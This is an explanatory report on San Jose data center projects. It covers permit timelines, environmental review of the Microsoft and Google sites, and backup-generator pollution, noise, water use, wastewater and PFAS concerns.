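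### The Microsoft approval in Alviso

Microsoft's 99 MW data center at 1657 Alviso-Milpitas Road took almost five and a half years to get through the process. The company applied to the city on 21 November 2019, and its Energy Commission docket number dates from the same year. The commission finished the state's part on 13 July 2022, almost 32 months after the application, when it certified the environmental impact report and granted the small power plant exemption.

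The city took nearly 33 months more, during which it asked for changes to the roads and utilities around the site, including a wider Zanker Road and a 1,150-foot extension of McCarthy Lane. The changes required moving a visitor center at the regional water agency's purification plant. Microsoft also revised parts of the data center. According to SF YIMBY's *Microsoft Data Center Approved by San Jose Planning Commission*, the 2019 plan stalled and the city later processed it with a 2022 request for parking exemptions.

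The city therefore did not review the project continuously for all five years, and the last round of review appears to have taken about two. The permit's file number, CP23-016, suggests that the city opened the final version of the case in 2023, and the community meeting followed that August.

The city wrote an addendum to cover the changes. The signed notice, included in the Santa Clara County Clerk-Recorder's *CEQA Filing Cover Sheet* (2025), lists the same floor area and maximum load as the 2022 report. The Planning Commission approved the revised project and determined that it would not have a significant effect on the environment.

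The hearing was moved from 12 to 26 March 2025, and the Planning Commission approved the project on 9 April. According to the city's hearing notice, people could watch on Zoom but could comment only in person.

State records of the approval are inconsistent about whether the project will have a significant environmental impact. The answer is "yes" in the online summary of the City of San José's *Addendum to the San José Data Center Final Environmental Impact Report* (2025), but "no" in the signed notice and in a later CEQAnet entry for the water agency's own approval. The "yes" may be a clerical error or refer to effects before mitigation. The signed notice is the better record of what the city decided.

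An addendum was a reasonable choice. The earlier report was less than three years old and covered a data center of the same size on the same site. Most of the changes were to the surrounding roads and utilities.

### How long approvals take

The table shows the time from application to planning approval. For pending projects, it shows how long they had waited by late July 2026.

| Project | Maximum load | Filed | Approved | Time |
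|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oaks (Equinix) | 99 MW | July 2015 | January 2017 | 18 months |
| Trade Zone Boulevard (STACK) | 91 MW | February 2022 | May 2023 | 15 months |
| Alviso-Milpitas Road (Microsoft) | 99 MW | November 2019 | April 2025 | 5 years 5 months |
| 5853 Rue Ferrari (research facility) | 49 MW | September 2025 | December 2025 | 3 months |
| 300 Holger Way | Not given | 2025 | July 2026 | 6 to 18 months |
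| Orchard Parkway (Microsoft) | 97.8 MW | November 2022 | Pending | 44 months |
| 300 South 1st Street | Not given | October 2024 | Pending | 21 months |
| 323 Terraine Street | Not given | April 2025 | Pending | 15 months |
| 350 West Trimble | Not given | June 2025 | Pending | 13 months |
| 180 Park Avenue | Not given | August 2025 | Pending | 11 months |
| 5977 Silver Creek Valley Road | 99 MW | July 2026 | Pending | Under 1 month |

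The Holger Way range is wide because only the year of filing is clear, from the file number. The other dates come from the city's list and may not all mark the start of a review. The Trimble project, for example, has a 2023 file number but a filing date of June 2025. The list can also lag behind decisions. The July version did not show Holger Way as approved, even though it included an application filed five days after that approval.

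San Jose took at least 14 months to approve each of the three large new data centers it has approved, and three of the six pending projects had already waited longer than STACK's took from start to finish. For large new buildings, these dates do not support The Santa Clara's December 2026 statement that the city was fast-tracking data center approvals.

The two quickest approvals were probably Rue Ferrari and Holger Way, which both reuse existing buildings. Holger Way is the first known data center approval since the PG&E agreement. These two projects are the residents' best evidence that a project can move quickly, but their simpler applications explain the speed at least as well as special help from the city would.

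Planning approval can also be a small part of the total wait. The City of San José's *Equinix Data Centers (SV-12, SV-13, & SV-14)* page shows that SV12, which PG&E connected in January 2026, is part of the Great Oaks project approved in 2017. The city based that approval on an initial study, a shorter assessment that agencies use to decide whether they need a full report. Equinix applied for its state exemption three years after that approval. The site was still open fields in December 2021, and the first building got power more than ten years after Equinix applied to the city.

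### Google's project on Disk Drive

Google applied in March 2026 to replace a warehouse at 5087 Disk Drive with up to three research and development buildings and 250 MW of electrical capacity. The city lists this as a large energy-use project rather than a data center because its definition of a data center depends on who uses the computers. Google told San José Spotlight, for the article *Is Google hiding a data center project in North San Jose?*, that the site would be for internal use only, with computing labs for engineers who work on its chips.

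Critics judged the project by its equipment. Kelly Abreu, an engineer and co-founder of the nonprofit Mission Peak Conservancy, saw "row after row after row of stacks of hardware" in the blueprints, which also show cooling towers, a substation and several generator yards. Abreu said research facilities use a tenth of the energy of a data center. Shaolei Ren, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of California, Riverside, thought the plans "almost surely" pointed to a data center. Ren said research would not need this equipment unless it required a data center, as AI training does.

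A Google spokesperson denied that the project would be a data center, saying it would not have a data center's standard backup power because no outside customers would depend on it. The generator yards show that Google plans some backup power, which is consistent with the claim that it will have less than usual.

Both sides may be describing the same building accurately. The Energy Commission defines data centers as buildings designed for "high-density computing equipment, such as server racks", whoever uses them, so Google's labs would probably qualify. Under the city's definition, though, a building where Google trained AI models only for itself might still count as research. Residents therefore can't learn much from the denial about how much cooling the site will need or how many servers it will hold.

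Councilmember David Cohen said the label was not important to him and that he cared about how Google would power and cool the site. Marcos Espinoza of Alviso in Action called the project's description "disingenuous" and a "smack in the face" to a mostly Latino community that already lives with industrial pollution.

The label affects which permit Google needs. The company applied for a site development permit and said that a data center would require a special use permit. The city's rules are less clear. Its project list says that large energy-use projects also need special use permits, but it lists Google's pending application under a site development permit, and the city approved the Rue Ferrari facility by amending a site development permit. These permits generally deal with buildings and layout, so residents may have less room to argue that the use does not belong on the site. The label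 may matter less under the city's proposed standards, which cover both categories.

CEQA applies no matter what the city calls the project, but the city intends to rely on environmental reports from 2000 and 2013 instead of doing a full new review. City planner Cort Hitchens said that, based on the project description and information the city had received, none of the conditions that would require another report applied. Those conditions include changes to a project or its surroundings that would cause new or much worse environmental effects, and important new information about those effects.

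The city's plan for Google is much harder to defend than its addendum for Microsoft. The Microsoft report studied the same data center less than three years before the city acted, while the newer of the two reports the city plans to use for Google was 13 years old when Google applied. CEQA sets no expiry date for reports, and these may have assumed heavy industrial use of the land. But the city would need to show that they cover the effects of a site that could draw 250 MW, a quarter of San Jose's current load.

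The Energy Commission could still become involved, because its authority depends on a site's generators, not on what the city calls the building. If Google installed backup generators that could supply 50 MW or more of the site's demand, it would have to apply to the commission. Above 100 MW, it would need a full power plant license. Residents could use the number and size of the generators in Google's plans to judge whether either requirement applies.

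## Air pollution and noise from generators and cooling equipment

Once construction ends, backup generators are the main source of toxic air pollution on a data center site. Data centers have them because customers expect the servers to keep running when the grid fails. At Great Oaks, the 36 large diesel generators would power the servers and their cooling, and the three small ones would power fire alarms, fire pumps and lighting. The tanks beneath them would hold enough fuel for at least 30 hours at the site's maximum demand, according to the California Energy Commission.

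### How often the generators run

In most years the engines run mainly for testing. State rules allow each engine up to 50 hours of testing and maintenance a year. Equinix proposed a limit of 20 hours, and the commission expected the engines would rarely need more than 12. Equinix would test one engine at a time, so neighbors would not normally breathe exhaust from all 39 at once.

Outages are harder to predict. Two other Equinix data centers in San Jose ran generators for only an hour each between 2016 and September 2020. The PG&E transmission lines chosen to supply Great Oaks had not left any customer without power since 2007.

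Robert Sarvey, who challenged the project before the commission, cited less reassuring figures from the Bay Area Air Quality Management District (the Air District). The Air District gathered information from 45 data centers for the 13 months to September 2020, and 20 of them had run generators for reasons other than testing. The commission replied that 75% of those engine hours came in August and September 2020, when extreme heat caused power shortages. It also calculated that the generators at the 20 sites had run only 0.07% of the time.

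Over 13 months, that percentage comes to about 6.7 hours per engine, more than half of what the commission expected for a year's testing. In a bad year, outages and power shortages can add noticeably to the pollution from tests.

### What the engines emit

Diesel exhaust contains nitrogen oxides (NOx) and fine particles less than 2.5 micrometers across (PM2.5). Fine particles can reach deep into the lungs and contribute to heart attacks and asthma attacks. NOx helps form ozone and more fine particles, and one type, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the airways. California treats diesel soot as a toxic air contaminant because long-term exposure probably causes lung cancer.

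Gas engines give off much less soot than diesel engines but still produce NOx. Microsoft's generators in Alviso burn gas, so the diesel results for Great Oaks are a poor guide to pollution there.

The large engines at Great Oaks have particle filters, and catalysts that use urea to break down NOx. This equipment lets them meet Tier 4, the strictest federal emission standard for such engines. The commission estimated that testing would release 16.2 tons of NOx a year, above the Air District's threshold of 10 tons. It based this estimate on the higher emission rates of the older Tier 2 standard, probably because many tests are short and catalysts do little until the exhaust is hot. Fine particles from testing came to about 112 pounds a year, against a threshold of 10 tons.

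### What an Air District permit limits

An Air District permit limits how long each engine can run for testing. For a China Mobile data center about 560 feet from Great Oaks, the district set the limit at 29 hours a year, well below the state maximum. In an emergency, the engines can run for as long as the outage lasts.

The district also requires developers to offset their NOx with credits for cutting pollution elsewhere in the region. Equinix had to offset all 16.2 tons, and the California Energy Commission's *Stack Trade Zone Park Draft Environmental Impact Report* (2023) relies on the same requirement for STACK's 36 three-megawatt and three one-megawatt generators. Offsets make sense for ozone, which forms and spreads across the Bay Area, but they don't reduce pollution beside the generators.

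### The cancer risk estimate for Great Oaks

A health risk assessment estimates how much a project would raise the chance of illness for people nearby. For Great Oaks, Equinix entered the engines' expected soot emissions and five years of weather data into a computer model to calculate soot concentrations at homes, schools and workplaces. A second program converted those concentrations into cancer risk, assuming residents would breathe the air for 30 years and workers for 25. Commission staff then ran their own assessment with updated figures.

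The nearest homes begin about 710 feet from the closest exhaust stacks, and staff estimated the added cancer risk there at 1.13 in a million. The wind usually blows from the northwest, so the highest estimated risk at any home, 2.98 in a million, was at a house about 2,400 feet to the southeast. Thirty years of exposure at that level would be expected to cause about three cancers in a million people. The Air District considers a project's risk significant above 10 in a million.

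The highest result for a school was 2.21 in a million, at the edge of Los Paseos Elementary. For workers it was 4.95, at a site about 240 feet away. One point on the project's fence line reached 25.4, but the commission did not apply the threshold there because nobody would spend decades at that spot.

All these results assume that every engine runs for 50 hours a year. Soot emissions and the estimated risk rise in proportion to running time. The table scales the commission's two highest results to other running times.

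| Hours per engine each year | Where the figure comes from | Risk at the worst-affected home (per million) | Risk at the worst-affected workplace (per million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Upper end of expected testing | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 20 | Equinix's proposed limit | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 29 | China Mobile's permit | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| 50 | State maximum, used in the assessment | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 101 | Workplace reaches the threshold | 6.0 | 10.0 |
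| 168 | Home reaches the threshold | 10.0 | 16.6 |

Using 50 hours therefore makes the published risk two and a half times what it would be under Equinix's own limit. The risk at the worst-affected home would reach the threshold only if every engine ran for a full week each year for 30 years. A single two-day outage in that period would add about 0.1 in a million to the risk.

The particle filters affect the risk even more than the testing hours do. Equinix assumed soot emissions of 0.015 grams per horsepower-hour, a tenth of the federal limit for large Tier 2 engines. If the engines emitted soot at the limit, the risk at the worst-affected home would be about 12 in a million with just 20 hours of testing a year.

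Construction poses a greater risk to that home than testing does. The commission estimated a risk of 3.59 in a million from diesel equipment and trucks over about four years of building. Equinix also added up the risks from permitted pollution sources within 1,000 feet and got a worst-case total of 89.8 in a million, not far below the separate threshold of 100 in a million for all local sources.

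Exhaust can also cause harm other than cancer. The commission compared fine particle levels with air quality standards but did not estimate asthma attacks or deaths. Generator testing would add at most 0.013 micrograms per cubic meter to the yearly average, below the threshold of 0.3. San Jose's air already exceeded the standard by the commission's measure, which used the highest recent reading. That reading was from 2018, when wildfire smoke probably raised it.

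### What a long outage would do to the air

Nitrogen dioxide can harm people within an hour, so the state limits the hourly level to 339 micrograms per cubic meter. The commission found that testing the worst-placed engine, together with existing pollution, could bring the level to about 291, or 86% of the limit. The assessment covers outages in much less detail.

Sarvey argued that several engines running for hours would probably push it over the limit. The commission rejected this because he offered no evidence, but it also declined to model an outage. Staff would have had to guess how many engines would run, at what load and in what weather, and the commission considered the results too speculative to be useful. It added that California's air districts do not normally require such modeling for emergency equipment.

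The Air District had asked the commission only to illustrate various scenarios using records of past generator use. That was reasonable, since a few plausible outages would have given residents some idea of the range of possible pollution levels. The assessment is good evidence that routine testing at Great Oaks carries a low cancer risk, but it does not show whether the air nearby would stay within the hourly limit in a long outage. That is hard to predict because hot catalysts would remove much of the NOx, but many engines would be running at once.

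### Health costs across the country

Researchers who study the whole industry have found much larger harm, mostly from power plants. The best-known estimate is in *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024), first released as *The Unpaid Toll*. Shaolei Ren, the professor who thought Google's San Jose plans pointed to a data center, is a co-author.

The researchers used COBRA, a screening model from the US Environmental Protection Agency. It estimates where the wind will carry a given quantity of pollution, calculates the resulting illness and deaths, and puts a dollar value on them. The researchers assigned data centers a share of each region's power plant pollution equal to their share of its electricity use. For generators, they assumed data centers emit 10% of what their permits allow. The table shows their central estimates.

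| Year | On-site generators | Power plants |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.51 billion, 32 deaths | $6.16 billion, 401 deaths |
| 2028, slower growth | $0.90 billion, 54 deaths | $10.78 billion, 650 deaths |
| 2028, faster growth | $1.61 billion, 97 deaths | $19.29 billion, 1,165 deaths |

Power plants account for 92% of the 2023 cost. The total is about 1.3% of the health cost of all fuel Americans burn in power plants, factories, homes and other fixed sites. The deaths are model estimates rather than deaths that doctors have traced to data centers. The model's pollution data reflect regulations in force in 2018.

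In the worst-affected counties, the cost per household is about seven times the national average. Several of those counties are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centers in neighboring Virginia. Backup generators at Virginia's data centers impose costs of $220 million to $300 million a year, and the cost per household is highest in Fairfax City, at about $100. If those generators emitted everything their permits allow, the cost would be ten times as high.

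The 10% assumption fits past behavior fairly well. Virginia's data centers emitted about 7% of their permitted amounts in 2023, while some in Quincy, Washington, have emitted between 3% and 12%. But the share could rise. As Han and colleagues note, federal regulators have clarified that data centers may, under certain conditions, run generators for up to 50 hours a year to support the grid when there is no emergency. A data center could then cut its demand on a hot afternoon by switching to diesel, which would help the grid but add pollution on days when ozone is often high.

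The researchers warn against using their results to judge individual projects. Their figures would probably overstate the harm from a typical San Jose data center, because most of the generators in Northern Virginia meet only Tier 2 emissions standards and California's grid burns almost no coal. Much of the power plant pollution would also fall on people outside the city. Local generators account for a small share of the national cost, but they are a more direct concern for people in Alviso or near Great Oaks than that share suggests.

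More recent work looks at ways to reduce the harm. *Predicting Public Health Impacts of Electricity Usage* (2025) presents *HealthPredictor*, a model that forecasts which fuels will supply the grid and estimates the health costs of the resulting pollution, so that large users could shift their demand to cleaner hours. Han and colleagues tested a similar idea on one technology company's 13 US data center locations and found that moving computing work between them could in theory cut the company's estimated health cost by 26%, from $393 million to $290 million, with almost no change in carbon emissions.

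On-site power can cause more harm when a data center uses it every day. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026) describes an air pollution hotspot that crossed state lines. That case is a poor comparison for Microsoft's gas generators in Alviso, which the company can run only in emergencies and for limited testing. It would become relevant if a San Jose developer wanted to generate its own power while waiting for PG&E service.

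### Fan noise and how to measure it

Generators are loud, but fans and other cooling equipment run day and night. Decibels (dB) measure sound level, and each increase of 10 dB means ten times the sound energy and seems about twice as loud. Hertz (Hz) measure frequency, or pitch, in vibrations per second.

Most noise rules use A-weighted decibels, or dB(A), which count low frequencies less because people hear them less well. At 125 Hz, a low hum, the weighting subtracts about 16 dB, so a 60 dB hum counts as about 44 dB(A).

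Fans and transformers produce steady low tones. The frequency of a fan's main tone, in hertz, is its number of blades times its revolutions per minute, divided by 60. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) reports that acoustic consultants used this formula to trace a 118 Hz hum at a North Dakota data center to six-blade fans turning about 1,180 times a minute. Transformers in North America hum at about 120 Hz. Low tones travel farther than high ones and pass more easily through walls and around barriers, so the sound dampeners in San Jose's proposed standards may not work equally well on every kind of noise.

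A data center can meet a dB(A) limit while people indoors still hear a hum. Bray and Dominici recommend that cities also use C-weighted measurements, which give more weight to low frequencies, and record the level at each frequency. They would keep dB(A) because nearly all research on noise and health uses it.

Their review of public records gives a wide range of levels:

| Site | Reported level | Source of the readings |
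|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Prince William County, Virginia | Up to 65 dB(A) at night, and about 48 to 55 after a fan retrofit | Mainly residents |
| Vantage, Sterling, Virginia | 51 to 53 dB(A) at a residential property line | A county supervisor |
| xAI, Memphis and Southaven | 39 to 70 dB(A) | A mayor |
| Microsoft, New South Wales, Australia | Generator at 75 to 77 dB(A) from 1 meter, and 52 to 58 from 20 to 60 meters | Professional consultants |

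These readings are not a sound basis for ranking the sites, because they come from different distances and instruments. Most of the sites came to public attention through residents' complaints, so quiet data centers are probably missing. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) gives a narrower range of 40 to 59 dB for nearby communities. Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed measurements at any named large US data center, and their list includes no site in San Jose.

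The type of cooling probably affects noise the most. Air-cooled chillers and evaporative cooling towers both need powerful fans, so Microsoft's use of recycled water in Alviso does not guarantee a quiet site. Systems that carry liquid directly to the chips need less airflow. The quietest designs might be 15 to 30 dB quieter than the loudest air-cooled ones, but this estimate comes from equipment ratings, and researchers have not yet compared whole data centers.

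### Effects on sleep and health

The World Health Organization recommends keeping nighttime noise below a yearly average of 40 dB(A) outdoors and 30 dB(A) indoors, according to *FDTD Model of Noise Pollution from an AI Data Center* (2026). Most noise levels reported near data centers exceed the outdoor figure. But many are short readings, some of which may include traffic noise, so they do not prove that a data center exceeds the recommended yearly average.

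There is good evidence that noise annoys people and disturbs their sleep, though most of it comes from studies of roads, railways and aircraft. Researchers have consistently linked low-frequency noise with annoyance, while the evidence that it affects sleep is suggestive but weaker. Bray and Dominici found no study that compared the health of people living near data centers with their noise exposure. They describe harm from data center noise as a hypothesis, but a plausible one, because the sound is continuous, low-frequency and present at night.

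Research on similar noise provides reasonable support for residents who say a hum keeps them awake, but much less for claims that data center noise causes heart disease or other lasting illness. Future studies will have to separate the effects of noise from those of diesel exhaust, traffic and poor housing, which often occur in the same neighborhoods.

### Infrasound

Infrasound is sound below about 20 Hz, too low for most people to hear unless it is very strong. San Jose residents told The Santa Clara that "harmful infrasound" was among their main concerns. The BL:UF's newsletter article *The Noise Coming Off Data Centers Might Be Making Neighbors Sick* reports that people elsewhere have linked it to headaches, nausea, insomnia and high blood pressure, but calls the cause an open scientific question.

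The measurements so far point to audible low-frequency noise rather than infrasound. The tones that Bray and Dominici found in complaints were mostly between 70 and 140 Hz, at least three times the upper limit of infrasound. Many residents may be using "infrasound" for a deep hum that they can hear or feel, which has been documented in several cases.

Data centers could still produce some infrasound. By the fan formula, a six-blade fan would produce it at fewer than 200 turns a minute, and some very large cooling fans are that slow. Ordinary dB(A) readings would almost entirely miss it, since the weighting subtracts about 50 dB at 20 Hz and more below that. A low reading on a city's meter therefore doesn't rule out infrasound, but residents have no published measurements showing that it reaches harmful levels near data centers.

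San Jose could test the claim fairly cheaply. Bray and Dominici propose placing calibrated instruments outside homes and in bedrooms, running unattended meters for at least three days, and comparing the results with background noise from a separate location. If the microphones also recorded below 20 Hz, the survey would show whether residents near a San Jose data center are exposed to infrasound, an audible hum or mostly traffic noise.

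## Water use and wastewater

The cooling equipment that makes noise also determines how much water a data center uses. There is no total for data center water use in San Jose or Santa Clara County. Valley Water, the county's water wholesaler, counts about 91 data centers in the county but sells only to local water retailers. As far as it knows, those retailers do not track data centers separately. Data centers belong to a broad group of business and institutional customers that uses about 26% of the county's water. Judging their effect on water supplies therefore means relying on estimates for individual projects.

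### How cooling uses water

Fans or liquid carry heat away from the chips, and equipment outside the building releases it into the air. The amount of water a site needs depends mostly on how that equipment releases the heat.

With evaporative cooling, warm water from the building trickles through a tower while fans pull air past it. Some of the water evaporates, cooling the rest, which returns to the building. Evaporating one gallon removes about 2.6 kilowatt-hours of heat, so removing 1 MW of heat this way uses almost 400 gallons an hour. But it saves electricity, because a tower can cool water below the temperature of the outside air, so chillers (large refrigeration machines) do less of the cooling.

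With air cooling, fans blow outside air across sealed coils, and chillers draw more power on hot days. This method needs no water but uses more energy, according to Valley Water. At a site limited to 99 MW, extra power for chillers leaves less for servers.

With closed-loop cooling, the same liquid circulates through sealed pipes, often right up to the chips. Operators fill the loop once and top it up after maintenance. But the loop only moves heat to the outside of the building, where either dry radiators or an evaporative tower releases it. A developer who promises a closed loop may therefore still use a lot of water if the building has an evaporative tower. If the chips can tolerate warm liquid, dry radiators can release the heat on most days without chillers, which saves both water and electricity.

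Microsoft chose a mix of dry and evaporative cooling for its Alviso site. The radiators run dry in cool weather. Above 75°F, the system wets pads in front of them to cool the incoming air, according to the California Energy Commission's 2021 draft report on CEQAnet.

### Water use at four San Jose sites

Water agencies measure large volumes in acre-feet. One acre-foot is 325,851 gallons, enough to cover an acre one foot deep. A California home typically uses 0.3 to 0.5 acre-feet a year.

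The cooling methods in the table and the volume for Rue Ferrari come from the City of San José. The volume for the Microsoft site comes from the commission's draft.

| Site | Maximum load | Cooling | Expected water use per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great Oaks (Equinix) | 99 MW | Air | None needed for cooling |
| Trade Zone Boulevard (STACK) | 91 MW | Air | None needed for cooling |
| Alviso-Milpitas Road (Microsoft) | 99 MW | Radiators with wetted pads, recycled water | 423 acre-feet |
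| 5853 Rue Ferrari (research facility) | 49 MW | Evaporative chillers, drinking water | 29.55 acre-feet |

Microsoft's 423 acre-feet would supply roughly 850 to 1,400 homes, but less than one acre-foot would be drinking water. The total includes landscaping, but it still looks high because the cooling system wets its pads only in warm weather. Removing all the heat from the site's expected 77 MW by evaporation year-round would take about 800 acre-feet. The estimate may be deliberately cautious. Construction would use another 51 acre-feet, mainly to control dust.

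An earlier industrial project approved for the same land would have used 1,673 acre-feet of recycled water and 129.5 acre-feet of drinking water a year, far more than Microsoft's smaller project. The city found in 2017 that it could supply both amounts even through several dry years in a row, and the commission relied on that finding for Microsoft's project.

The city's July list does not give a cooling method for any of the six data centers then under review. Three of the applications, for Orchard Parkway, West Trimble and 180 Park Avenue, include water tanks, but these can be used for firefighting or cooling.

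### If many sites used drinking water

The Rue Ferrari facility would use 26,360 gallons of drinking water a day. That is 9.6 million gallons a year, or about 29.5 acre-feet, enough for 60 to 100 homes. The City of San José calls this a very small increase, about 0.017% within San Jose Water Company's service area. That percentage puts the area's total use at about 174,000 acre-feet a year.

That is hard to dispute for a single site, but the estimate is surprisingly low for a 49 MW facility with evaporative chillers. If the facility ran at full load all year, evaporating that much water would remove only about 6% of its heat. It may use water only on the hottest days or run well below its maximum load. The Microsoft estimate is seven times as high per megawatt of maximum load.

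The table uses both rates to show what would happen if more sites relied on drinking water. The last row covers the 1,630 MW that developers of 11 projects have requested. The percentages are shares of the 174,000 acre-feet.

| Sites using drinking water | At Rue Ferrari's rate | At the Microsoft site's rate |
|---|---|---|
| One 49 MW site | 30 acre-feet (0.017%) | 209 acre-feet (0.12%) |
| Ten 49 MW sites | 296 acre-feet (0.17%) | 2,090 acre-feet (1.2%) |
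| All 1,630 MW | 980 acre-feet (0.57%) | 6,960 acre-feet (4.0%) |

Even the highest figure would not exhaust the supply, although 4% would be difficult to provide in a drought. Sites would need most of their water in hot weather, when gardens need it too, so their share of summer demand would be larger than these yearly averages.

The scenario in the bottom row is unlikely. Some developers will choose air cooling, some projects will shrink or be dropped, and several sites would buy from the city's own water system instead. California law also forbids using drinking water for cooling where recycled water is available and affordable, and San Jose has similar rules. The city's list does not explain why Rue Ferrari will use drinking water. KQED reported that the proposed standards would require recycled water or low-water cooling.

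### The recycled water supply

San Jose's recycled water comes from wastewater from homes and businesses. The San José-Santa Clara Regional Wastewater Facility, near Alviso, treats it to a standard suitable for irrigation and cooling. The city runs the distribution program, South Bay Water Recycling, and two retailers sell the water within San Jose, according to the City of San José's *Water* page on recycled water use.

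The recycled water program began in 1993 to reduce the flow of fresh water into the salt marshes at the southern end of the bay, according to *Utilities and Service Systems*, a chapter of a draft environmental report on housing plans. Using more of the water for cooling would serve that purpose. Cooling towers already use the program's water in neighboring Santa Clara, where 41 industrial sites use recycled water, according to the City of Santa Clara's *Recycled Water Utility* page. The program blends in purified water to improve the quality.

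Microsoft's site is well placed to use recycled water. It is less than a mile from the treatment plant and needs only about 2,900 feet of new pipe to reach an existing recycled water line. A July 2026 notice on CEQAnet lists that connection as part of the project's supporting works. Sites elsewhere in the city may need much longer pipes.

There is plenty of wastewater to recycle. In 2021 the plant treated an average of 110 million gallons a day, or about 123,000 acre-feet a year. About 13% of it, roughly 16,000 acre-feet, became recycled water, and the rest flowed into the bay. Against those totals:

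- Microsoft's site would use 2.6% of the recycled water.
- Google's 250 MW project on Disk Drive, if it used water at the same rate per megawatt, would need about 1,070 acre-feet, or 6.7%.
- All 1,630 MW of requested projects would need about 43% of the recycled water, but less than 6% of the wastewater.

Supplying Microsoft should therefore be easy, but supplying every project would probably require more treatment equipment, pumps and pipes. The system also has to be large enough for peak demand, which could be several times the yearly average if every site wets its cooling pads on the same hot afternoon.

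Data centers would probably also compete with Valley Water for the wastewater. The agency plans to turn wastewater into 24,000 acre-feet of drinking water a year by 2035 and 32,000 by 2050, according to its *Pure Water Silicon Valley* (2025). The full-scale plant would stand at its purification center, beside Microsoft's site. But the 2035 target, today's recycled water use and water for all the requested data centers would add up to about 47,000 acre-feet a year, well under half of what the wastewater treatment plant handled in 2021. The total would be somewhat higher because purification loses some water.

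Gilroy, at the southern end of the county, is stricter. It requires large commercial and industrial customers to connect to its recycled water system, according to Valley Water's *Recycled Water Committee Meeting Minutes* (2026). Officials there are arranging recycled water for a planned Amazon data center that would use about 300 acre-feet a year once its first two phases are complete.

### What evaporation leaves behind

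When water evaporates, the salts and metals dissolved in it stay behind. Suppose a cooling tower takes in 100 gallons and 75 of them evaporate. The remaining 25 gallons contain all the original salt, at four times the concentration. If this continued, minerals would coat the equipment, so operators regularly drain some of the water into the sewer and replace it.

The drained water also contains any chemicals the operator has added, typically to prevent scale and corrosion and to kill bacteria. It can pick up copper or zinc from pipes and metal surfaces. San José Spotlight reported in June that such discharges can affect drinking water and rivers if they aren't properly treated.

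Evaporation does not create salt or metal, so a site sends to the sewer roughly the amounts that arrived in its water supply, plus any that it added or that wore off its equipment. Air-cooled sites like Great Oaks and Trade Zone have no regular discharge of this kind.

The commission expected Microsoft's site to discharge up to 130,000 gallons of wastewater a day, compared with an average water supply of about 378,000 gallons. If all the wastewater came from cooling, its salts would be about three times as concentrated as those in the incoming water. The concentration could be higher on the hottest days, because the site would take in more water than average.

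### Whether the treatment plant can handle it

Masheika Allgood, who researches data centers and AI ethics, said in San José Spotlight's *San Jose wants to set standards for data center development* that there have been "no studies, no reports, nothing written" about the chemicals data centers discharge or whether the local treatment plant can remove them. Allgood said most contaminants from AI data centers are highly toxic and unlike those a treatment plant normally handles.

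The commission's draft report on Microsoft comes closest to an official answer. It concluded that the plant's permit allows it to treat the site's industrial and sanitary wastewater, and that it has room to do so. The 130,000 gallons would use about 0.2% of the plant's 57 million gallons a day of spare capacity. The regional water quality board monitors whether the plant complies with its permit.

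That analysis covers volume. The commission did not review the individual chemicals in the wastewater or assess how well the plant removes each one, so Allgood's question remains unanswered for this site.

Because of dilution, one data center would probably make little difference. Microsoft's wastewater would be about one gallon in every 850 that reach the plant. If its concentration of some metal were ten times that of the other wastewater, the average level at the plant would rise by about 1%. With 1,630 MW of data centers discharging at the same rate, the rise would be about 17%. This is an extreme case because it assumes that none of them use air cooling, but it is a good reason to study the projects together.

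Allgood's claim is too broad for ordinary cooling towers. Offices, hospitals and factories have used them for decades, and engineers know what their wastewater contains. Federal rules also require large treatment plants to control what industrial customers put into the sewer. The claim is more persuasive for newer liquid-cooling systems, whose additives vary by manufacturer and may reach the sewer if an operator drains a loop. Ordinary treatment also removes little dissolved salt.

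Angelina Cayabyab, a San Jose resident who used to work for the Air District, wants developers to disclose whether a data center is for AI, partly because of what it might discharge. The cooling type and a list of additives would be more useful to the treatment plant, because two AI data centers can produce very different wastewater. The city could also test the discharge from an operating data center.

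Linda Hutchins-Knowles, a co-founder of Mothers Out Front Silicon Valley, worries that these chemicals could contaminate local drinking water. Contamination through the sewer is unlikely today because the plant's water goes to the bay or to recycled water customers. The risk would matter more if Valley Water starts making drinking water from the same wastewater. Its purification equipment should remove nearly all salts and metals, but some small molecules are harder to filter out, and engineers would need to know which chemicals to test for.

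### Reports of discolored water in Georgia

In its June article, San José Spotlight also wrote that residents' water in Morgan and Newton counties, Georgia, became discolored after Meta built its data centers. The article cites no water tests or other evidence that the data centers caused the discoloration.

The timing alone does not establish a cause. Even if construction was responsible, for instance by stirring up sediment in nearby wells, that would be a different problem from cooling wastewater. The Georgia reports are therefore weak evidence about what San Jose's data centers might put into the sewer. They better support testing any private wells near a building site before and after construction.

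### PFAS and the proposed ban

PFAS, or per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances, are a group of thousands of synthetic chemicals. They are called "forever chemicals" because their carbon-fluorine bonds are so strong that many of them, or the compounds they turn into, last a very long time in the environment. Researchers have linked some of them to health problems, including certain cancers.

A data center can contain PFAS in several places:

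- **Refrigerants:** Many chillers use fluorinated gases that count as PFAS under broad definitions. The gases stay in sealed circuits unless they leak, and then they mostly escape into the air. Some of them break down into another persistent chemical that returns to the ground in rain.
- **Immersion fluids:** Some operators submerge servers in a fluorinated liquid that boils at a low temperature and carries heat away as vapor. Other systems use oils, or water mixed with glycol, which are not PFAS.
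- **Fire suppression:** Some gases that protect server rooms are PFAS, as are some older firefighting foams.
- **Cables and seals:** Fluorinated plastics insulate wires and line hoses because they resist heat and chemicals.

None of this shows that a particular San Jose data center releases PFAS into water. Recycled water is another possible source, since treated wastewater often contains small amounts of PFAS from homes and businesses. Evaporation would concentrate the PFAS along with the salts.

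San Jose's groundwater already contains PFAS. The City of San José's *Intent to Adopt a Mitigated Negative Declaration* describes a planned treatment plant that would use a resin to filter up to 20,000 gallons a minute from existing drinking water wells at Williams Road. The notice does not connect the contamination with data centers.

Focal News reported that, at the time of the December march, Mahan said he had worked with colleagues on "additional legislation that would ban PFAS", separate from the standards. It was unclear whether the council would take up the ban on 8 December.

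The effect of a ban would depend on how it defined PFAS and which products it covered. Developers could fairly easily comply with a ban on fluorinated immersion fluids, because they have other ways to cool chips. A ban on every product that contains PFAS could rule out common refrigerants, cables and perhaps the servers themselves, unless it included exemptions.

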